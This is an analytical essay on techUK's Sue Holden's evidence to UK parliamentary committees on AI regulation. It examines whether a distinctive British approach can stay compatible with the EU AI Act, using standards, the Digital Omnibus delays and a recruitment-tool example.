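Holden told the MPs that the UK should keep its own approach to AI but make it compatible with other countries' rules, above all the EU's. Dawn Butler suggested that these aims contradicted each other. They are consistent if "compatible" means that a firm can obey both sets of rules at once, but then lighter British rules save an exporter very little. The committee supported a separate British approach and quoted Holden's criticisms of the EU, but gave much less attention to her request for compatibility.

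### Why a separate approach had to be compatible

Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked Holden whether she preferred countries to coordinate their rules or compete over them. Holden wanted some of each. She told the Science and Technology Committee that there was "no harm" in a distinctive pro-innovation approach, which would show companies around the world what to expect if they came to the UK. But because AI products cross borders, she thought harmonisation with other countries was essential even for the British market to succeed.

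Her main reason was that many techUK members sell in the EU. The EU's AI Act would apply to them wherever they were based, if their systems produced outputs in the EU. A company in Leeds that scored loan applications for a bank in Lyon would come under the Act even if the software ran only in Leeds. She also feared that conflicting national rules would fragment the global market.

She described the Act's reach accurately, but many firms that come under it have little or nothing to do. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted in its final report that the European Commission expects the vast majority of uses to count as minimal risk and carry no new duties. The same report suggests that she was right to worry about fragmentation, and not only in Europe. It cites a count of 89 bills mentioning AI in 20 American states by 11 January 2024, on top of more than 100 carried over from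 the previous year.

### A standards hub and a testing toolkit

Long Bailey also asked which international approaches to regulation were well designed. Holden named two projects, neither of which is a law.

The Alan Turing Institute runs the UK's AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory. Technical standards are agreed specifications, such as how to test a system's accuracy or document its data. The hub helps organisations find the standards that apply to them and tells them when they can comment on new ones. Holden thought this work mattered more now that the UK had left the EU and might have less access to negotiations there.

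Standards matter a great deal to exporters because the AI Act sets broad requirements, such as human oversight, and leaves most of the technical detail to industry standards. If a firm follows the official European standards, regulators presume it meets the requirements those standards cover. BSI still represents the UK in European standards bodies, so British firms can influence the standards even though British ministers have no vote on the Act. Florian Ostmann, who led the Turing's work on the hub, gave the Communications and Digital Committee another reason for the hub, which was that regulators needed help judging which standards were relevant to them and whether a certificate gave them enough information about a product.

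Holden's other example was AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit from the government of Singapore. A company runs technical tests on its system and checks its own processes, and can then use the results to show the government that it is deploying AI responsibly. Holden said AI Verify was still at an early stage and advised the UK to watch how it developed.

Singapore's AI Verify could save a firm work abroad only if other countries accepted its results. A good AI Verify report does not satisfy any requirement of the EU's AI Act.

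### Her criticisms of the EU's Act

Holden said that the draft Act was centralised and inflexible, that it regulated "a definition of AI" whereas the UK might regulate outcomes, and that its "static list" of high-risk uses would need constant updating.

Her point about the definition had some merit in January 2023, because the Commission's 2021 draft defined AI by listing programming techniques, including some ordinary statistical methods. But the definition only determined which software the Act covered, and a company's duties depended mostly on how the software was used. Companies had no new duties for a spam filter and many for a recruitment tool, and a few uses were illegal. techUK had itself recommended similar tiers of risk in March 2022. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and defined AI partly by autonomy and adaptiveness, the two characteristics the UK government had chosen.

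The list of high-risk uses was never entirely static, because Article 7, in both the draft and the final Act, lets the Commission add uses without a new Act unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The final version also lets it remove uses, and the Commission has to review the list every year. But it can add a use only within the eight areas already listed, such as employment and law enforcement. The EU would have to amend the Act itself to cover a dangerous use in a new area, so Holden's criticism applies only to the list of areas.

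She was also less opposed to a common view of high risk than this criticism suggests. In October 2023 she told the Lords that regulators could not each define high-risk AI differently, and asked for a common framework. Such a framework need not be a list, but it would limit individual regulators' freedom.

At the same hearing, Holden argued that generative AI, which produces text and images, had left the EU "scrambling" to update its draft. She was right, because the 2021 draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. But the EU ended up with duties for the developers of those models, whereas the white paper she was defending placed none on them.

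The EU's rule-making on AI is more centralised than its enforcement. Each member state chooses its own authorities, though the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Spain created a new body, while Ireland and the Netherlands gave the job to existing ones. A small exporter might reasonably worry more about inconsistent enforcement across 27 countries than about too much central control.

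### Delays to the Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI were due to start two years later. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules.

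Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the omnibus does not change the Act's basic structure. But it gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the system is somewhat more centralised than when Holden criticised it. The omnibus also adds two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

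Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began. This supports Holden's emphasis on standards. It also gives some support to her complaint about inflexibility, because the EU needed a new law to move a deadline. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and companies did not have a final text until a few weeks before the original date. Still, the EU did move the deadline when the timetable proved unrealistic.

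### Butler's charge of contradiction

At question 91, Butler told Holden that there was "a bit of a contradiction" between Holden's comments on international regulation and her criticism of the EU. Holden asked her to explain. Butler said that Holden disliked the EU's direction and thought the UK could be more pro-innovation, and then moved on to facial recognition.

Holden apologised if she had given the wrong impression and said she was not "completely anti" the EU's approach. She said it was different from the UK's and that it would take time to see which was better. Nearly four years later, the two still cannot be compared fairly because the EU's main high-risk duties have not started.

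This reply softened her criticism but did not address the contradiction. She had given a better answer one question earlier, when she said that the UK and EU had very similar ethical foundations and agreed on transparency, explainability, safety and security. Governments with the same aims can ask companies for much the same evidence under different laws. But Holden had also used "compatibility", "alignment" and "harmonisation" interchangeably. A country's rules can be compatible with its neighbours' rules and still be distinctive, but they become less distinctive as the country aligns them.

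### One recruitment tool in London and Paris

Suppose a British company sells the same software to employers in London and Paris. The software ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the company says an optional feature can read their emotions in video interviews.

In Paris, the ranking tool will be classed as high-risk. From December 2027 the company will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, write detailed documentation and make sure a person can oversee the results. Because it is based outside the EU, it will also have to appoint a representative there. In London it has to comply with equality and data protection law, but the UK has no recruitment regulator to apply the white paper's principles, as Michael Birtwistle pointed out to the Lords.

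The British rules let the company build the tool to the EU's requirements and sell it in both cities, so to that extent Holden's two claims are consistent. But the company has to do the work for Paris anyway, so lighter rules in London save it almost nothing. The savings go to rivals that sell only in Britain. This weakens her argument that a distinctive approach would attract international companies, since most of them will want to sell in Europe too. Freedom to experiment isn't much of an advantage either, because the Act exempts research and prototyping before a product's release.

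The emotion feature is harder to handle because the EU bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the UK does not. The Commission interprets the ban as covering job candidates. The company can still obey both sets of rules if it removes the feature in Paris and either maintains two versions or drops it in London too. Butler was right on this point, because full alignment would mean a British ban, which would be hard to reconcile with the flexibility Holden wanted.

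New British requirements could create extra work for companies even where the UK and the EU want the same thing. For example, the committee later proposed that developers should publish statistics on bias. If the UK chose a different measure of bias from the one in the European standards, a company selling in both markets would have to test the same tool twice. Avoiding this duplication is the best argument for Holden's request for compatibility, and a shared standard would do it without either side changing its law.

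### What the committee did with the argument

In paragraph 112 of its interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted Holden's criticisms that the EU's approach was centralised, inflexible and reliant on a static list. It said she had "expressed reservations", which was fair. But it left out her remark in the same answer that the approach was not necessarily bad, her call for alignment immediately after the criticisms, and her softer comments to Butler.

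The committee cited her alongside Hugh Milward of Microsoft, who had called the EU "a model of how not to do it". It then quoted an open letter in which executives from 150 businesses warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, had answered the same question as Milward by recommending Singapore. But according to the UK Parliament transcript, he also said that some elements of the EU's approach were worth looking at and that he "would not rule them all out". By leaving out these remarks, the committee made industry look more united against the EU than it was.

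The government had already accepted the need for compatibility in principle when its March 2023 white paper made interoperability with other countries' frameworks one of six functions for central government to support. The committee listed this function but was more interested in diplomacy. It wanted the government to invite as many countries as possible to its AI safety summit, and to set up a separate forum for liberal democracies to protect one another from hostile uses of AI. It saw the EU mainly as a rival whose law might become the default.

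By its final report, the committee had visited Brussels and Washington and could describe a nearly finished Act. It noted that the Commission would update the high-risk list, a point it had left out when quoting Holden. It also repeated Milward's remark, which was by then 15 months old and about an earlier draft.

The committee concluded that both the EU and US approaches had downsides. It said that critics found the EU's approach top-down and prescriptive, and that member states might apply it unevenly. The US approach, it said, imposed requirements only on federal bodies and relied on voluntary commitments from developers. That does not match the committee's account, earlier in the chapter, of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests and report the results. President Trump revoked the order in January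 2025.

The committee accepted that the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because the EU market is too big to ignore, might apply to AI. It answered that Britain's distinctive approach and the success of the November 2023 summit had shown the importance of the UK's role. This may be true of diplomacy, but the recruitment company still has to meet the EU's requirements.

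The committee rejected "harmonisation for harmonisation's sake". It thought some differences between countries were inevitable and might reflect healthy competition, and it doubted that a global system of AI governance, which Holden had not asked for, was realistic or desirable. The committee reported that the UK, US and EU had recognised the importance of interoperability in a joint declaration at Seoul that May. It did not suggest how to achieve interoperability for companies, beyond recommending that the next government keep taking part in international standards bodies.
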